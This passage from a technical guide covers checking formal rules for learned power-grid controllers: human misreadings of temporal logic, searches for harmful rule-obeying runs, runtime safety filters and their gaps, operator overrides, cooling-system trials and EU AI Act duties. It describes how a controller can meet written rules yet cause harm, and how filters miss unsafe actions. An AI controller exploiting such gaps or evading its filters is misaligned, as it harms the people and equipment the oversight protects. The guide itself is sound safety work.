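Hurley, Paleja and colleagues (2024), in *STL: Still Tricky Logic*, tried to improve on this with active learning, a teaching method in which people work through a problem instead of only reading about it. They used a simpler game, in which one blue player had to reach a goal within 30 steps without coming within one square of a stationary red player. Each of the 55 participants judged ten sets of rules as valid or invalid, so guessing would score 50%.

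A control group only had to answer "valid" or "invalid". Two other groups had to draw three winning runs that obeyed the rules before answering "valid", or one losing run that obeyed them before answering "invalid". For one of these groups, software checked each run and rejected any that broke the rules.

| Group | Accuracy | Average time |
|---|---|---|
| Control | 62% ± 13% | 20 minutes |
| Drew runs, no feedback | 66% ± 16% | 36 minutes |
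| Drew runs, with feedback | 67% ± 16% | 40 minutes |

Overall accuracy was 65% ± 15%, and the groups did not differ significantly. After Hurley and colleagues excluded people who gave up, each group had 13 to 15 people, so the experiment could easily have missed a real improvement of ten percentage points. Even with that improvement, about a quarter of the answers would be wrong. Accuracy was higher than in the earlier experiment, but that experiment offered three answers and used a different game, so the difference is not evidence of progress.

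The runs help explain the result. Without feedback, 34% of them broke the rules. When the rules were invalid, wrong answers were more likely than right ones to come with runs that obeyed the rules. Those participants understood the rules well enough to find ways of winning, but finding three does not show that losing is impossible.

One participant took a better approach, imagining that the robot wanted to get caught and asking whether the rules would stop it. For a power network, the equivalent is to look for the schedule that does the least while still following the rules. Someone who did this with the battery rules would probably think of discharging for one minute in ten.

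### Common misreadings of temporal logic

Some errors come from misunderstanding a single operator. In *Little Tricky Logic*, Greenman, Saarinen and colleagues (2022) surveyed students and researchers over two years and catalogued their mistakes with linear temporal logic (LTL). The table applies four of the misreadings to a power network.

| Rule | Misreading | Actual meaning |
|---|---|---|
| "If the voltage is low, the battery discharges", without "always" | It applies all day | It applies only at the first reading |
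| "The battery discharges until the voltage recovers" | The voltage might never recover | The voltage must recover |
| The same rule | The battery must stop when the voltage recovers | The battery may go on discharging |
| "Eventually the breaker opens and never opens again" | The breaker opens exactly once | It may open many times before the last |

About half of the 57 students in one round, and two of the 29 researchers, treated "until" as if its second condition might never come true. When people wrote formulas, the most common error was leaving out an "always". Students got 47% of their formulas wrong in that round, and researchers got 28% wrong. Both groups made fewer errors when describing an existing formula in English (23% for students and 15% for researchers).

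In *Misconceptions in Finite-Trace and Infinite-Trace Linear Temporal Logic*, Greenman, Prasad and colleagues later surveyed 24 people, most of them specialists, through a symposium on temporal logic for AI. These respondents made errors in 34% of the formulas they wrote and 20% of the formulas they described. When shown a single run and asked whether it satisfied a formula, they were wrong only 8% of the time.

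People also misread rules written in restricted English. In *An Empirical Study of the Intuitive Understanding of a Formal Pattern Language*, Henkel, Hauff and colleagues tested how well people understood English sentences with a fixed form that software can convert into formulas. Computer scientists and requirements engineers, many with links to the car industry, judged whether timing diagrams satisfied these sentences. The 26 people without training in the language were right 75% of the time, and the 10 with training 79%. Participants with experience in formal logic scored much higher, while experience in requirements engineering made no clear difference.

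The sentence "If R holds, then S holds after at most 1 second" has the same gap as Rule 1. It requires S to hold only briefly, but a reader could reasonably expect S to continue. The language's designers were inconsistent, since the unconditional version, "R holds after at most 1 second", requires R to hold permanently from then on. An operator who approves "the voltage is back in the band after at most 10 minutes" may think the rule requires the voltage to stay there.

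### Why people do better on single formulas

The players in the game experiments had to combine several rules with a map and work out whether any permitted run ended badly. In the study by Ye and Yin described earlier, participants compared a restated formula with a requirement they had written themselves, and those using the larger language models accepted a formula in nearly every session. This difference in tasks could explain why the results seem to conflict. Someone can be good at comparing a formula with a requirement and poor at finding bad outcomes that a set of rules permits, just as someone can proofread each clause of a contract without noticing that it has no clause on late payment.

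The measures also differ, because acceptance is not the same as accuracy. Small error rates add up over a set of formulas. The strongest translators in that study got 98.4% of formulas right. At that rate, if errors are independent, a set of 20 formulas has a 72% chance (0.984²⁰) of being entirely correct. A set with no translation errors can still have the gap in the battery example.

### What the games leave out

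Siu and colleagues do not apply their figures to real robots, and an operator should not use 45% or 65% to estimate how often plant engineers are right. Most participants were new to both the logic and the game. An engineer knows the plant, remembers past incidents, and can spend a week on a review that a participant had to finish in minutes. Engineers also face consequences for a bad approval, while a participant who answered wrongly missed out on less than a dollar in the earlier experiment and two dollars in the later one.

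Other differences make the engineer's task harder. In the games, winning had an exact definition, the red players stood still, and everything relevant was on the map. A real network has hundreds of changing measurements, and the people responsible for it may disagree about what counts as harm. An engineer who has approved many good sets of rules may also expect the next one to be good. The experiments can't show which of these influences is stronger. But they remove the main reason for relying on unaided reading, the assumption that formal rules are easy to understand.

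### Searching a simulator for a harmful run

Falsification is an automated search for a counterexample, commonly a run in which a system breaks a rule. To test whether the rules are sufficient, engineers can instead search for a run that obeys every rule and still causes harm. The search in the previous section varied the conditions faced by one trained policy. This search also varies the actions, so a harmful run is a warning about any controller that might behave that way.

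The operator has to define the harm separately from the rules. For the pump motor, it could be "more than 30 minutes below 0.90 in the hour". The program then gives each simulated run the score

score = min(m₁/s₁, m₂/s₂, h/s₃)

where m₁ and m₂ are the robustness of the two rules, h is how far the run exceeds the threshold for harm, and the s values put the three quantities on comparable scales. A positive score means that the run obeys both rules and causes harm. With scales of 0.05, 80 percentage points and 30 minutes, the schedule in the table scores

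min(0.01/0.05, 64/80, 24/30) = min(0.2, 0.8, 0.8) = 0.2

The program keeps varying the highest-scoring runs, as in the earlier search. The scales affect how quickly it finds a counterexample but not whether a run counts as one.

A search that finds nothing may have missed a rare case, so it doesn't prove that the rules are sufficient. Such a search also can't find a harm that nobody has defined. If the operator had never thought about motors, the score would contain no term for them. People can help by looking at unusual runs. Hurley and colleagues suggest automatically showing reviewers a varied set of runs that only just satisfy the rules. An engineer who sees a plot with the voltage at 0.88 for most of an hour can recognise the problem without a formula.

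Once the operator knows about the gap, the obvious repair is to require the voltage to stay up after it recovers:

Rule 1a: G[0,59](v < 0.95 → F[0,10] G[0,60](v ≥ 0.95))

This repair prevents the repeated dips but still allows one dip of any depth for up to ten minutes. A second search would find that gap too if its definition of harm covered short, deep dips. The engineer should therefore repeat the search after every repair.

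### Contradictions and rules that never apply

A repair can also make the rules impossible to obey together. Rule 1a allows at most ten low readings during the peak, so the battery has to discharge for at least 50 minutes. If it starts at 60%, it ends at 10% and breaks Rule 2. The controller will then have to break one of the rules, and the operator should decide in advance which one.

Software can check a set of formal rules for contradictions. *A Tree-Shaped Tableau for Checking the Satisfiability of Signal Temporal Logic* (2025) uses the definition from an international standard, in which a set of requirements is consistent if none of them contradict each other. The check looks for at least one signal that satisfies them all. According to *STLSat* (2026), automated tools can do this in seconds and may return either an example signal or the conflicting requirements. The paper describes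 such checks as especially valuable for automatically extracted rules, because these may contain noise, repetition or contradictions.

In the battery example, the formulas alone would pass this check, because holding the voltage at 0.97 and the charge at 60% all day would satisfy both rules. The conflict appears only when the check includes the demand and the battery's capacity, so the engineer has to supply those facts as extra formulas or run the check on a model of the equipment.

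A set of rules can also pass a consistency check only because the example signal never includes the situation in which they conflict. Suppose one rule requires the battery to discharge whenever the line is overloaded, and another forbids discharging while a crew is working on the line. A day with no crew satisfies both, so the set passes. To find the conflict, the engineer has to ask for a run in which the line is overloaded while a crew is working on it. With many rules, it makes sense to start with pairs that control the same equipment.

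Vacuity checking finds rules that hold only because their condition never comes true. If a rule begins "if the voltage exceeds 110" but the signal measures voltage as a fraction of nominal, the condition can't occur and the rule protects nothing. To detect this, a program searches the equipment model for a run in which the voltage eventually exceeds 110. If there is none, an engineer should inspect the rule. A similar test finds redundant rules. The program combines the negation of one rule with all the other rules, and if no signal satisfies the combination, that rule adds nothing. A redundant rule isn't dangerous in itself, but it may be a mistranslation of one that should have added something.

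Greenman and colleagues point out that a formula can pass a vacuity check and still be wrong because its author misunderstood the logic. Rule 1 is consistent, applies during every dip, and isn't redundant.

### Changing a rule on purpose

One way to find such misunderstandings is to change a rule slightly and look for runs that the two versions treat differently. The rule's author can then judge whether the rule should allow each run. *A Misconception-Driven Adaptive Tutor for Linear Temporal Logic* (Prasad, Greenman and colleagues, 2025) bases its changes on mistakes that people are known to make, such as dropping an "always" or an "eventually". Random changes are less useful because few people would make the resulting errors.

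For Rule 1, the changes might look like this:

| Change | Run that separates the two versions | Original rule | Changed rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drop "always" | Normal at minute 0, then 0.88 from minute 5 onwards | Fails | Holds |
| Drop "eventually" | One reading of 0.94, the rest normal | Holds | Fails |
| Shorten the deadline to 5 minutes | One dip lasting 8 minutes | Holds | Fails |
| Add "and stays there for an hour" | The battery schedule with repeated dips | Holds | Fails |

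The last change produces the harmful run without defining harm or mentioning motors. It matches a common misreading. Prasad and colleagues recorded 2,261 answers from about 254 users of their online tutor, and 23% of the answers were wrong. The largest group of errors (29%) came from assuming an "always" that the formula didn't contain. A person who writes Rule 1 but means Rule 1a is making this error.

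Engineers can also use these changes to check the test signals. If dropping "always" from a rule doesn't change which recorded signals pass, the test set needs a signal in which the problem starts later. But the method only varies existing rules, so if an operator's rules cover only voltage and charge, it would not produce one about line temperature.

### Judging runs instead of formulas

In all these methods, software produces a specific run and a person decides whether it is acceptable. People make few errors when judging single runs, which is a good reason to divide the work this way. *Meaningful Human-in-the-Loop Checking of GenAI Synthesis for Restricted Languages* presents PICK, a tool that applies this idea to generated formulas. PICK collects several candidate formulas for one description, finds runs that some candidates accept and others reject, and has a person classify them. It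 then discards the candidates that conflict with the person's answers. If none are left, it reports a problem instead of returning the closest match.

Prasad, Greenman and colleagues (*Eventually, Understanding*, 2026) tested PICK with people who knew essentially no LTL and saw only the runs. Tasks with three to nine candidates took a median of 8 to 13 classifications. That is manageable for one important rule but would add up over a hundred rules. Prasad, Austen and colleagues warn that answering many questions, even simple ones, will tire people and lead to errors. The number of classifications measures effort, not whether people ended up with the formula they intended.

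Choosing the runs carefully can reduce the number of questions. The program in Roy and Huang's *Active Learning of Temporal Specifications through Distinguishing Queries* (2026) starts with ten labelled runs, lists every formula up to a certain size that fits them, and then asks only about runs on which two of these candidates disagree. When it compared every candidate, it identified all 36 target formulas from up to 5.1 million candidates, after an average of 6.2 further questions. It needed 2.5 when it showed only runs that were possible in a given environment. An operator could get a similar benefit by taking the runs from a simulator of the network.

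In these experiments, a simulated teacher answered the questions and labelled every run correctly. People will sometimes mislabel runs, and this program permanently discards every formula that conflicts with an answer, even if the answer is wrong. If a person mislabelled 8% of runs, as the specialists did when judging runs against formulas, the chance of at least one error in 16 answers would be 74% (1 − 0.92¹⁶). People might do better when judging runs against their own intentions, but it would still be sensible to repeat a few questions and look into any answers that change.

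Another option is to ask the user about behaviour in general. Barnaby, Ding and colleagues (2026), in *Choose, Don't Label*, argue that labelled examples are often error-prone and may not capture what the user wants, so their system asks a multiple-choice question whose options describe possible behaviour. For Rule 1, the question could be whether the voltage, once it recovers, must stay up for an hour, may drop again after ten minutes, or may drop again at once. One answer would close the gap, but only if the software generated this question.

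For some aids, the only evidence of usefulness is their developers' experience. *Temporal Logic Formalisation of ISO 34502 Critical Scenarios* (2024) describes STL Debugger, which lets people write a formula, see example signals for it, and revise it. Its authors found the tool useful for formalising dangerous driving scenarios, even though they already had a background in logic. *NeuroSTAR* (2026) describes a system that generates runs on which candidate formulas give different results, then uses those runs to guide revisions of the formulas.

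PICK and the program by Roy and Huang both help a person choose one formula. To test a whole set, the engineer can use the same kind of question with runs that satisfy every rule. The user studies did not measure whether this helps engineers find missing rules, but an operator can measure it locally. Someone removes a necessary rule from a set that has worked well, and several engineers review the remaining rules, half with only the formulas and half with simulated runs as well. The operator then counts how many in each group notice that a rule is missing.

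## Monitoring, overriding and correcting a controller in use

Reviews will not catch every weak penalty or missing rule, so the operator also needs protection while the controller is running. The penalty doesn't provide it, because it is used only in training, when a program subtracts it from the reward and adjusts the policy accordingly. In service, the policy turns measurements into actions without calculating the penalty, so it can still choose an action that would have been heavily penalised in training. Training also optimises an average, so a policy can score well overall and still act badly in rare conditions. Malik (2026), in *Hierarchical Reinforcement Learning with Runtime Safety Shielding for Power Grid Operation*, therefore calls a penalty "only a soft guarantee".

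### How a runtime safety filter works

A runtime safety filter checks each action before it reaches the equipment:

1. The policy proposes an action.
2. The filter predicts the effect, usually with a short simulation.
3. If the prediction is within the limits, the action goes ahead.
4. If not, the filter changes the action or blocks it and uses a fallback.

Suppose the policy proposes leaving the battery off, and the filter predicts a voltage of 0.943 at the last bus. The filter then tries discharging the battery at 10 kW, 20 kW and so on. At 50 kW the predicted voltage is 0.949, and at 60 kW it is 0.950. The filter sends the 60 kW command because it is the smallest change that meets the limit.

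Malik tested a filter for line overloads on simulated transmission grids. The filter simulates one step ahead, and if an action would overload a line, it substitutes "no action". Malik combined the filter with an ordinary policy and with a two-level one, in which a learned policy picks a general goal and a lower layer carries it out. In the table, a loading of 1 is a line's thermal limit. Each run lasted at most 200 steps.

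| Test | Controller | Steps survived | Average peak loading | Actions blocked per run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small grid, line outage | Ordinary policy, no filter | 50 | 1.21 | 0 |
| Small grid, line outage | Ordinary policy with filter | 158 | 1.14 | 23.6 |
| Small grid, line outage | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.85 | 0.25 |
| Large grid | Ordinary policy, no filter | 200 | 0.88 | 0 |
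| Large grid | Filter without the two-level policy | 200 | 0.91 | 18.8 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy, no filter | 200 | 0.98 | 0 |
| Large grid | Two-level policy with filter | 200 | 0.87 | 12.4 |

After an outage, the filter tripled the ordinary policy's survival time, but lines still went 14% over their limit on average. This is probably because the fallback is to take no action, which leaves a line overloaded if the outage has already overloaded it. A fallback therefore needs its own safety check, and the operator needs an alarm when no available action passes.

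The two-level policy did much better, but the filter blocked only one of its actions in every four runs, so the policy itself probably accounts for most of the improvement. Malik could have settled this by running the outage test on the two-level policy without a filter, but did not. On the large grid, the ordinary policy survived every step without a filter, which weakens Malik's conclusion that such policies are insufficient. The paper gives two different thresholds for the filter, describes the fallback in two different ways, and contains placeholder text for its figures, so engineers should treat its numbers as provisional.

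### What a filter can miss

Malik acknowledges that looking one step ahead may not catch overloads that build up slowly. The same problem arises with batteries. Suppose the evening peak starts at 5 p.m. and lasts eight 15-minute steps, and keeping the last bus above 0.95 uses 5 percentage points of charge per step. If the battery must stay above 20%, it needs 20 + 8 × 5 = 60% at 5 p.m. But if the electricity price jumps at 2 p.m., the policy may sell stored energy until the battery is down to 20%. The filter passes each sale because the afternoon voltage is fine. In the evening the voltage drops to 0.93, and the controller can't raise it because the battery is already at its minimum.

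The filter guarded against entry into the failure set when it should have guarded against entry into the backward reachable tube. The network entered the tube when the charge fell too low to recover before the peak. A filter can catch this by simulating the whole day or enforcing a simple reserve rule.

A filter built from the same generated specification as the penalty also shares that specification's errors. If the specification omits line temperature or uses the wrong meter, the filter will too. If the filter and the training simulator use the same network model, they also share any errors in that model.

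Suppose one action in 1,000 is unsafe and the filter misses 5% of unsafe actions. If its misses are unrelated to the policy's mistakes, about one action in 20,000 is unsafe and gets through. But if half of the unsafe actions come from an error in the specification that the policy and filter share, the filter misses all of those, and the rate rises to about one in 1,900. The operator should therefore have someone use equipment ratings and the grid code to write the filter's limits independently of that specification, and should keep the existing protective relays regardless of the filter.

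### Cooling systems where people kept the limits

Google's data-centre cooling is an early example of separate checks. In 2016, Google and its AI company DeepMind built a system that recommended cooling settings, which operators reviewed and applied by hand. The operators found this too much work. *Safety-first AI for autonomous data centre cooling and industrial control* (Gamble and Gao, 2018) describes the next version, which controlled the cooling directly.

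Every five minutes, a program in the cloud read thousands of sensors, predicted the effects of possible actions, and discarded any action it had low confidence in. It checked the chosen action against limits the data-centre operators had set. The local control system then checked the action against its own limits. Operators could leave AI control at any time, and the system would switch smoothly to the existing on-site rules. The system also made this switch automatically if it broke a safety limit.

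Gamble and Gao report that the improvement in cooling efficiency rose from 12% to about 30% over nine months. They kept the system within a narrow operating range, giving up some savings for safety. The comparison is with past performance, so other changes at the sites could have contributed.

Luo, Paduraru and colleagues (2022) worked with Trane, a building-management company, to adapt this approach to a university campus and a building with shops, flats and a clinic. Their paper, *Controlling Commercial Cooling Systems Using Reinforcement Learning*, describes how they obtained the limits.

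Facility managers could easily say whether a particular situation was unacceptable, but they had never had to list every limit in advance. After many discussions, Luo and colleagues had 59 limits on actions, such as the allowed range of a temperature setting, and 24 on measurements, such as the temperature of the supply water. They also found it "very hard to elicit specific penalty values", so they used explicit limits instead. Operators who try to set penalty values for violations, as recommended earlier, may have the same difficulty and should expect to start with wide ranges of values.

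Every five minutes, the program generated up to 100,000 combinations of settings that met the action limits. Ten neural networks predicted the energy use and the limited measurements for each combination. The program kept a combination only if

average prediction + standard deviation of the ten predictions ≤ limit

and usually chose the one with the lowest expected energy use. (For a lower limit, it would subtract the standard deviation.) The more the networks disagreed, the further a setting had to stay from the limit.

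Some of the limits turned out to be wrong. At times no combination satisfied all of them, which the team traced to conflicts between limits. The team also compared the program's choices with those of the existing rule-based controller and found that the limits had ruled out some efficient actions for no good reason. The existing controller also broke some of the stated limits. These signs reveal only limits that are too strict, so the operator has to look deliberately for limits that are too loose.

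The existing controller ran the building by default, and an operator had to flip a switch to let the learned controller take over. The existing controller resumed if the learned one broke a limit by more than a set tolerance or found no permitted action. Either company could also switch the learned controller off, and only a person could switch it back on. Requiring a person to restart it is worth copying, because it makes someone look at the cause first.

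To measure the energy savings, Luo and colleagues alternated the two controllers day by day for three months at each site and compared hours with similar weather and cooling demand. The learned controller used 9% less energy at one site and 13% less at the other. This design is stronger than a comparison with past years, but the trial covered only two sites in mild seasons, and the savings were smaller in hot weather.

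*A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) counts these trials as reinforcement learning but leaves out Google's system because no public primary source confirms its method. The distinction matters little for oversight, since both systems used explicit limits and could hand control back.

### Industrial use in 2025 and 2026

Learned controllers have since moved into heavier industry. Yokogawa (2025), a Japanese maker of plant control systems, reports that several reinforcement learning programs now directly control the removal of acid gases at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The company trained and evaluated them on a simulator, introduced them in three phases, and connected them to the plant's control system so that its existing safety functions still applied. In early results, the plant used 10% to 15% less steam and amine (the chemical that absorbs the gases)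 and about 5% less electricity, and operators intervened manually far less often. The detailed evaluation was still under way.

A year later, Yokogawa's *「AI制御」に対応し「AI推定」機能を搭載した「CENTUM R7.02」を開発・発売* (2026) announced a version of the company's standard plant control system with built-in AI functions. More operators may now encounter learned control as an ordinary software feature, without a research team on site.

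Data centres also continue to use it. *Data Center Cooling System Optimization Using Offline Reinforcement Learning* reports energy savings of 14% to 21%, with no limits broken, over 2,000 hours of experiments in a working data centre. The vendor FLUIX (2026) describes a system that controlled cooling at a data centre in Tennessee for several months, within bounds set by the operators, and kept to the site's service agreements throughout. Its savings are modelled rather than measured. Uptime Institute warns in *AI cooling optimization* (2026) that published savings are often not comparable and may be a poor guide to what another site would achieve.

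These accounts are evidence that learned controllers can work within safety limits that people set. None of them describes limits written by software, so they don't show how well such limits would work in use.

### What to monitor

An operator can learn a lot from a few records, especially when they change.

| Record | Example | What a change could mean |
|---|---|---|
| Margin to each limit | Lowest voltage of the day minus 0.95 | Growing demand, ageing equipment or a drifting sensor |
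| Prediction error | Filter predicted 0.957, meter read 0.949 | The filter's model is out of date |
| Filter interventions | Proposed action, predicted violation, replacement | The policy no longer suits the network, or a limit is wrong |
| Steps with no permitted action | Every option breaks a limit | Conflicting limits, or a network without enough equipment |
| Operator overrides | Time, action taken, reason in one sentence | A hazard missing from the specification |
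| Unfamiliar conditions | Demand above the highest value in training | Predictions and actions are less reliable |

A policy that minimises cost will often run close to a limit, so a small margin isn't a fault in itself, but a margin that shrinks month after month deserves attention. Operators should record the worst margin as well as the average, as Malik does.

Operators need a baseline for how often the filter intervenes. If interventions average two a week and occur independently, nine or more in one week would happen by chance about once in 4,200 weeks. Real interventions cluster on days with difficult weather, so the operator should compare weeks with similar weather before raising an alarm. A count of zero may mean that the policy is good or that the filter has stopped working. An engineer can test the filter by feeding it an action it should block, using a copy that isn't connected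 to the equipment. Few overrides can likewise mean that the controller is doing well or that the staff have stopped checking it.

A program can detect unfamiliar conditions by comparing current measurements with the ranges in the training data. This misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, such as high demand with an empty battery. Disagreement among several models, as in the cooling trials, can reveal some of these combinations, but models can also agree on a wrong prediction. Early in their project, Luo and colleagues found that their networks often predicted from the current state without using the proposed action, because the old controller had rarely varied its settings.

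Sensors need their own checks. In the cooling trials, the thermometer inside a chiller read 2°F higher than the one on the shared supply pipe, where the limit was 45°F. The controller learned to set the chiller to 47°F while still meeting the limit. Luo and colleagues present this as a useful adjustment, which it was if the pipe's thermometer was the accurate one. If the pipe's thermometer was reading low, the water was too warm. Recalibrating the chiller's thermometer could also suddenly make the learned adjustment wrong, so maintenance staff should tell whoever monitors the controller before recalibrating anything.

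### Taking control safely

An override can cause harm if it interrupts an action halfway. A controller that moves customers from one power line to another may have to operate two switches, and stopping after the first could leave those customers without power. Gill-Lakhowal (2026), in *Physical AI Safety*, makes this point about industrial robots and recommends defining approved exit states in advance. In tests, engineers can then withdraw the controller's authority at random moments and compare the result with the plan. They should also record how long the withdrawal takes to reach the equipment. Blocking new commands isn't always enough, because a battery told to discharge may continue until it receives another command.

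### From an override to a repair

The battery that ran out before the evening peak shows how an engineer can trace a fault. At 6:40 p.m. an operator sees a voltage of 0.93 at the last bus, takes control, and switches on a capacitor that the controller doesn't operate, and the voltage recovers. The operator writes "battery empty before the peak" in the log, and the system saves the measurements, the proposed actions and the filter's predictions for the whole day.

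The engineer first compares the voltage meter with a second instrument, because a faulty meter would make any change to the controller pointless. The meter is correct, so the engineer replays the day in the simulator with two schedules, the one the policy chose and one that saves the battery for the evening. The comparison can point to several repairs.

| Finding | What to change |
|---|---|
| The voltage was acceptable under the current standard | The limit, in the penalty, the filter and the monitoring |
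| The policy's schedule broke the limit and scored better | The penalty weight or shape |
| The policy's schedule caused harm without breaking any stated limit | The rules, by adding the missing one |
| The safe schedule scored better, but the policy didn't find it | The training data or the training method |
| The simulator doesn't reproduce the fault | The network model, before anything else |

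In this case, selling the energy in the afternoon earned 6 euros. The penalty is 5,000 times the violation, averaged over 33 buses, so one bus at 0.93 for eight steps costs

8 × 5,000 × 0.02 / 33 = 24.24 euros

The safe schedule scores about 18 euros better, so the weight is high enough. If the afternoon sale had earned 30 euros, the policy's schedule would have scored better, and the weight would have had to rise above 6,188.

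The engineer then looks at the training data, where the highest evening demand was 4.6 megawatts. Demand that evening reached 5.1 megawatts because many households had installed heat pumps. The training data included no evening when the battery needed so much charge. The lasting repair is to add days with demand up to, say, 5.5 megawatts and retrain the policy.

Retraining takes time, and the next warm afternoon could bring the same price jump, so the engineer adds a temporary rule to the filter until the new policy is ready. The rule blocks any discharge between noon and 5 p.m. that would take the battery below 60%. The filter also alerts the operator if the battery is already below 60% at noon, while there is still solar power to recharge it. The reserve depends on demand: if holding the voltage when demand is 5.5 megawatts uses 6 points of charge per step, the battery needs 68%.

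Raising the penalty weight would have made the policy more cautious on all days without training it for high demand, though it would have been quicker than any of this and might have seemed to work.

The engineer then reruns the earlier tests on the retrained policy, the penalty and the enlarged set of rules. The permanent test set now includes the day of the fault, as well as days that were not used in the repair. Luo and colleagues, who retrained their models daily, kept a few dozen simple checks based on known physical relationships, such as the extra energy that a second chiller uses when demand is low. The overall score became the main factor in deciding whether to deploy a new model. For a voltage controller, one check could be whether discharging the battery raises the predicted voltage at the end of the line.

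Once the change has formal approval, the new policy can run for a few weeks without controlling anything, while the engineer compares its proposals with the current controller's actions. Google likewise started with recommendations before moving to direct control.

### Learning from corrections

A correction can also teach the policy directly. Akter and Nazaripouya call their version human-AI teaming, although, as noted earlier, an algorithm plays the human. During training, a power-flow simulation previews each proposed action. If any voltage would leave the band, the algorithm tries switching a capacitor. If that isn't enough, it adjusts the battery's reactive power, which supports voltage without supplying energy, and then its active power. The size of each battery adjustment is

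voltage error ÷ voltage change per unit of power

At a voltage of 0.94, the error is 0.01. If each kilovar of reactive power raises the voltage by 0.0002, the battery needs to supply another 50 kilovars.

The corrections enter training in three ways. The program stores both the rejected action and the corrected one, and gives the rejected action a lower reward by at least a fixed gap. It also adds a term to the quantity that training minimises:

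policy loss = ordinary loss + ω × (policy's action − corrected action)²

The weight ω sets how strongly the policy imitates the corrections. A separate store of successful corrections also guides the policy, but its influence fades as training continues.

Akter and Nazaripouya switched the corrections off for the final test, which is the right way to find out what the policy learned. The full method had no voltage violations in that test and the lowest power losses of the five methods compared. But the test covered only 50 simulated days, so the true share of days with a violation could still be as high as 5.8%, at the 95% confidence level.

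The simulated human checks voltages against the same limits as the penalty, so it can't add knowledge that is missing from the specification. A real operator might notice a hot transformer or remember a past failure, but couldn't review thousands of training actions and would sometimes be wrong. Real overrides are better used first as test cases. After an engineer replays an override and confirms that it helped, the program can add the rejected and corrected actions to the training data.

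### Treating the written reward as evidence

All of these repairs begin after something has gone wrong. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) proposes a way to make a controller cautious before anyone has noticed the gap. The method treats a written reward as evidence of what its designer wanted, given the conditions the designer had in mind.

The paper's example is a robot whose designer expects grass and dirt paths and writes a reward for reaching a target quickly while staying off the grass. The robot later encounters lava. The reward has no term for lava, so a robot that follows it literally may drive straight through. The training area contained no lava, so a reward with a heavy lava penalty would have produced the same behaviour there. The written reward therefore gives no information about whether the designer minds lava.

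The method expresses this as a probability for each possible true reward, with weights w:

P(w given the written reward) ∝ P(w) × exp(β × w·φ) / Z(w)

Here φ counts what the robot encounters in the training area when it follows the written reward, such as steps on grass. P(w) is the probability of w before seeing the written reward, β is how good the designer is assumed to be at writing rewards, and Z(w) corrects for weights that score all behaviour highly. The count for lava is zero, so the written reward leaves every lava weight as likely as before. The robot then samples plausible rewards and picks the plan with the best worst-case score across them.

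A power network could have a similar gap if no line came near its limit during training. Suppose the true cost of an overload could be 0 or 10 per step, and two schedules are available on a new day.

| Schedule | Operating cost | Overloaded steps | Total if overloads cost 0 | Total if overloads cost 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 15 | 3 | 15 | 45 |
| B | 17 | 0 | 17 | 17 |

A controller that follows the written reward literally chooses A. The cautious controller compares the worst cases, 45 and 17, and chooses B.

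In simulated grid worlds, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that their method entered lava much less often than literal planning. It also worked when the robot had no lava detector and received only 50 noisy measurements for each square. It did worse when a classifier first labelled every square as grass, dirt or target. The labels are not a weighted sum of the measurements, so the true reward and its uncertainty were harder to infer. An engineer should therefore keep the raw measurements available to any method that looks for unfamiliar conditions. The designers in these tests were also simulated, and the method assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of known quantities.

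The method can also avoid unfamiliar things that would be useful. A controller using it might leave a newly installed battery idle, because nothing in training showed whether the designer wanted the battery used. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect that asking the designer follow-up questions will be key to solving this. In the battery example, one question to the operator would be enough. *Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) continues this work and tests it in simulated environments where new features keep appearing.

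## Approval, records and legal duties

A new or repaired specification should not go into service until a named person has approved it. That person may have to justify the decision years later to an accident investigator, a regulator or a successor, so they need to be able to show what the requirement was, the exact text the software produced, all the test results, including failures, and the conditions under which the approval holds.

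The EU AI Act is making part of this a legal requirement. Functional-safety standards have long required most of it for protective systems, and government agencies have published voluntary guidance on AI in industrial control. None of these texts deals specifically with generated penalties, so an operator has to work out how the texts apply.

### Which controllers the EU AI Act covers

The AI Act's main duties apply to "high-risk" systems. These include AI systems intended as safety components in road traffic, critical digital infrastructure, and the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. The duties for these systems were due to begin on 2 August 2026, but the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) moved the date to 2 December 2027. For AI safety components in regulated products such as lifts, the date is now 2 August 2028. For machinery, including industrial robots, the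 regulation instead tells the European Commission to write equivalent requirements into machinery law, and these must apply by 2 August 2028.

A controller already in service on the relevant date is exempt until its design changes significantly, but systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 regardless. It is unclear whether retraining a policy with a new penalty counts as a significant change, because the program keeps its structure but learns a different limit. An operator would therefore be unwise to rely on the exemption.

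It is also unclear whether a voltage controller is a safety component. Under the amended definition, a component qualifies if its purpose is to prevent or reduce risks to people or property, or if its failure would endanger them. A system used only to optimise aspects of performance unrelated to safety does not qualify, unless its failure would endanger health and safety.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) date from May, before these amendments. They focus on whether the AI system itself directly protects the infrastructure, and they exclude systems that only improve cost or efficiency. Another factor is whether a backup system could prevent the harm. The guidelines cover only operators that a member state has formally identified as critical entities, which could leave out many small networks.

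This allows two readings of the voltage example. Read narrowly, the policy minimises losses while protective relays keep the network safe, so it is not a safety component. A broader reading is that the policy also holds the voltage, and is a safety component because its failure could overheat motors or lines. The draft's electricity examples don't resolve this, because none describes a controller that operates equipment directly. The draft even puts two very similar tools for detecting anomalies in grid data in different categories. The closest comparison is with road traffic, where a system that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk and one that only analyses traffic flow is not. A controller that switches batteries without human approval is more like the system that adjusts the lights. The case is clearer still for a learned runtime safety filter, because its whole purpose is to prevent harm.

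Adding a human approver does not change a system's high-risk classification, because the draft treats human oversight as a duty that follows from that classification.

*EU AI Regulation Decoded* (2026), a newsletter, reports that the consultation closed on 23 July and that the Commission plans to adopt the final guidelines by the end of 2026. The guidelines will not be binding, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively (European Commission, 2026, general principles). An operator should therefore record which interpretation it has adopted and why.

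### Whether human oversight covers the penalty

The current text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page requires providers to design high-risk systems so that people can oversee them effectively "during the period in which they are in use". The supervisors must be able to understand a system's capacities and limitations, notice anomalies, interpret its output, override it, and stop it in a safe state.

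Read literally, this does not cover approving the penalty, because the penalty acts only during training. A formula in a runtime safety filter acts while the system runs, so supervisors must be able to see why the filter blocked an action and to overrule it.

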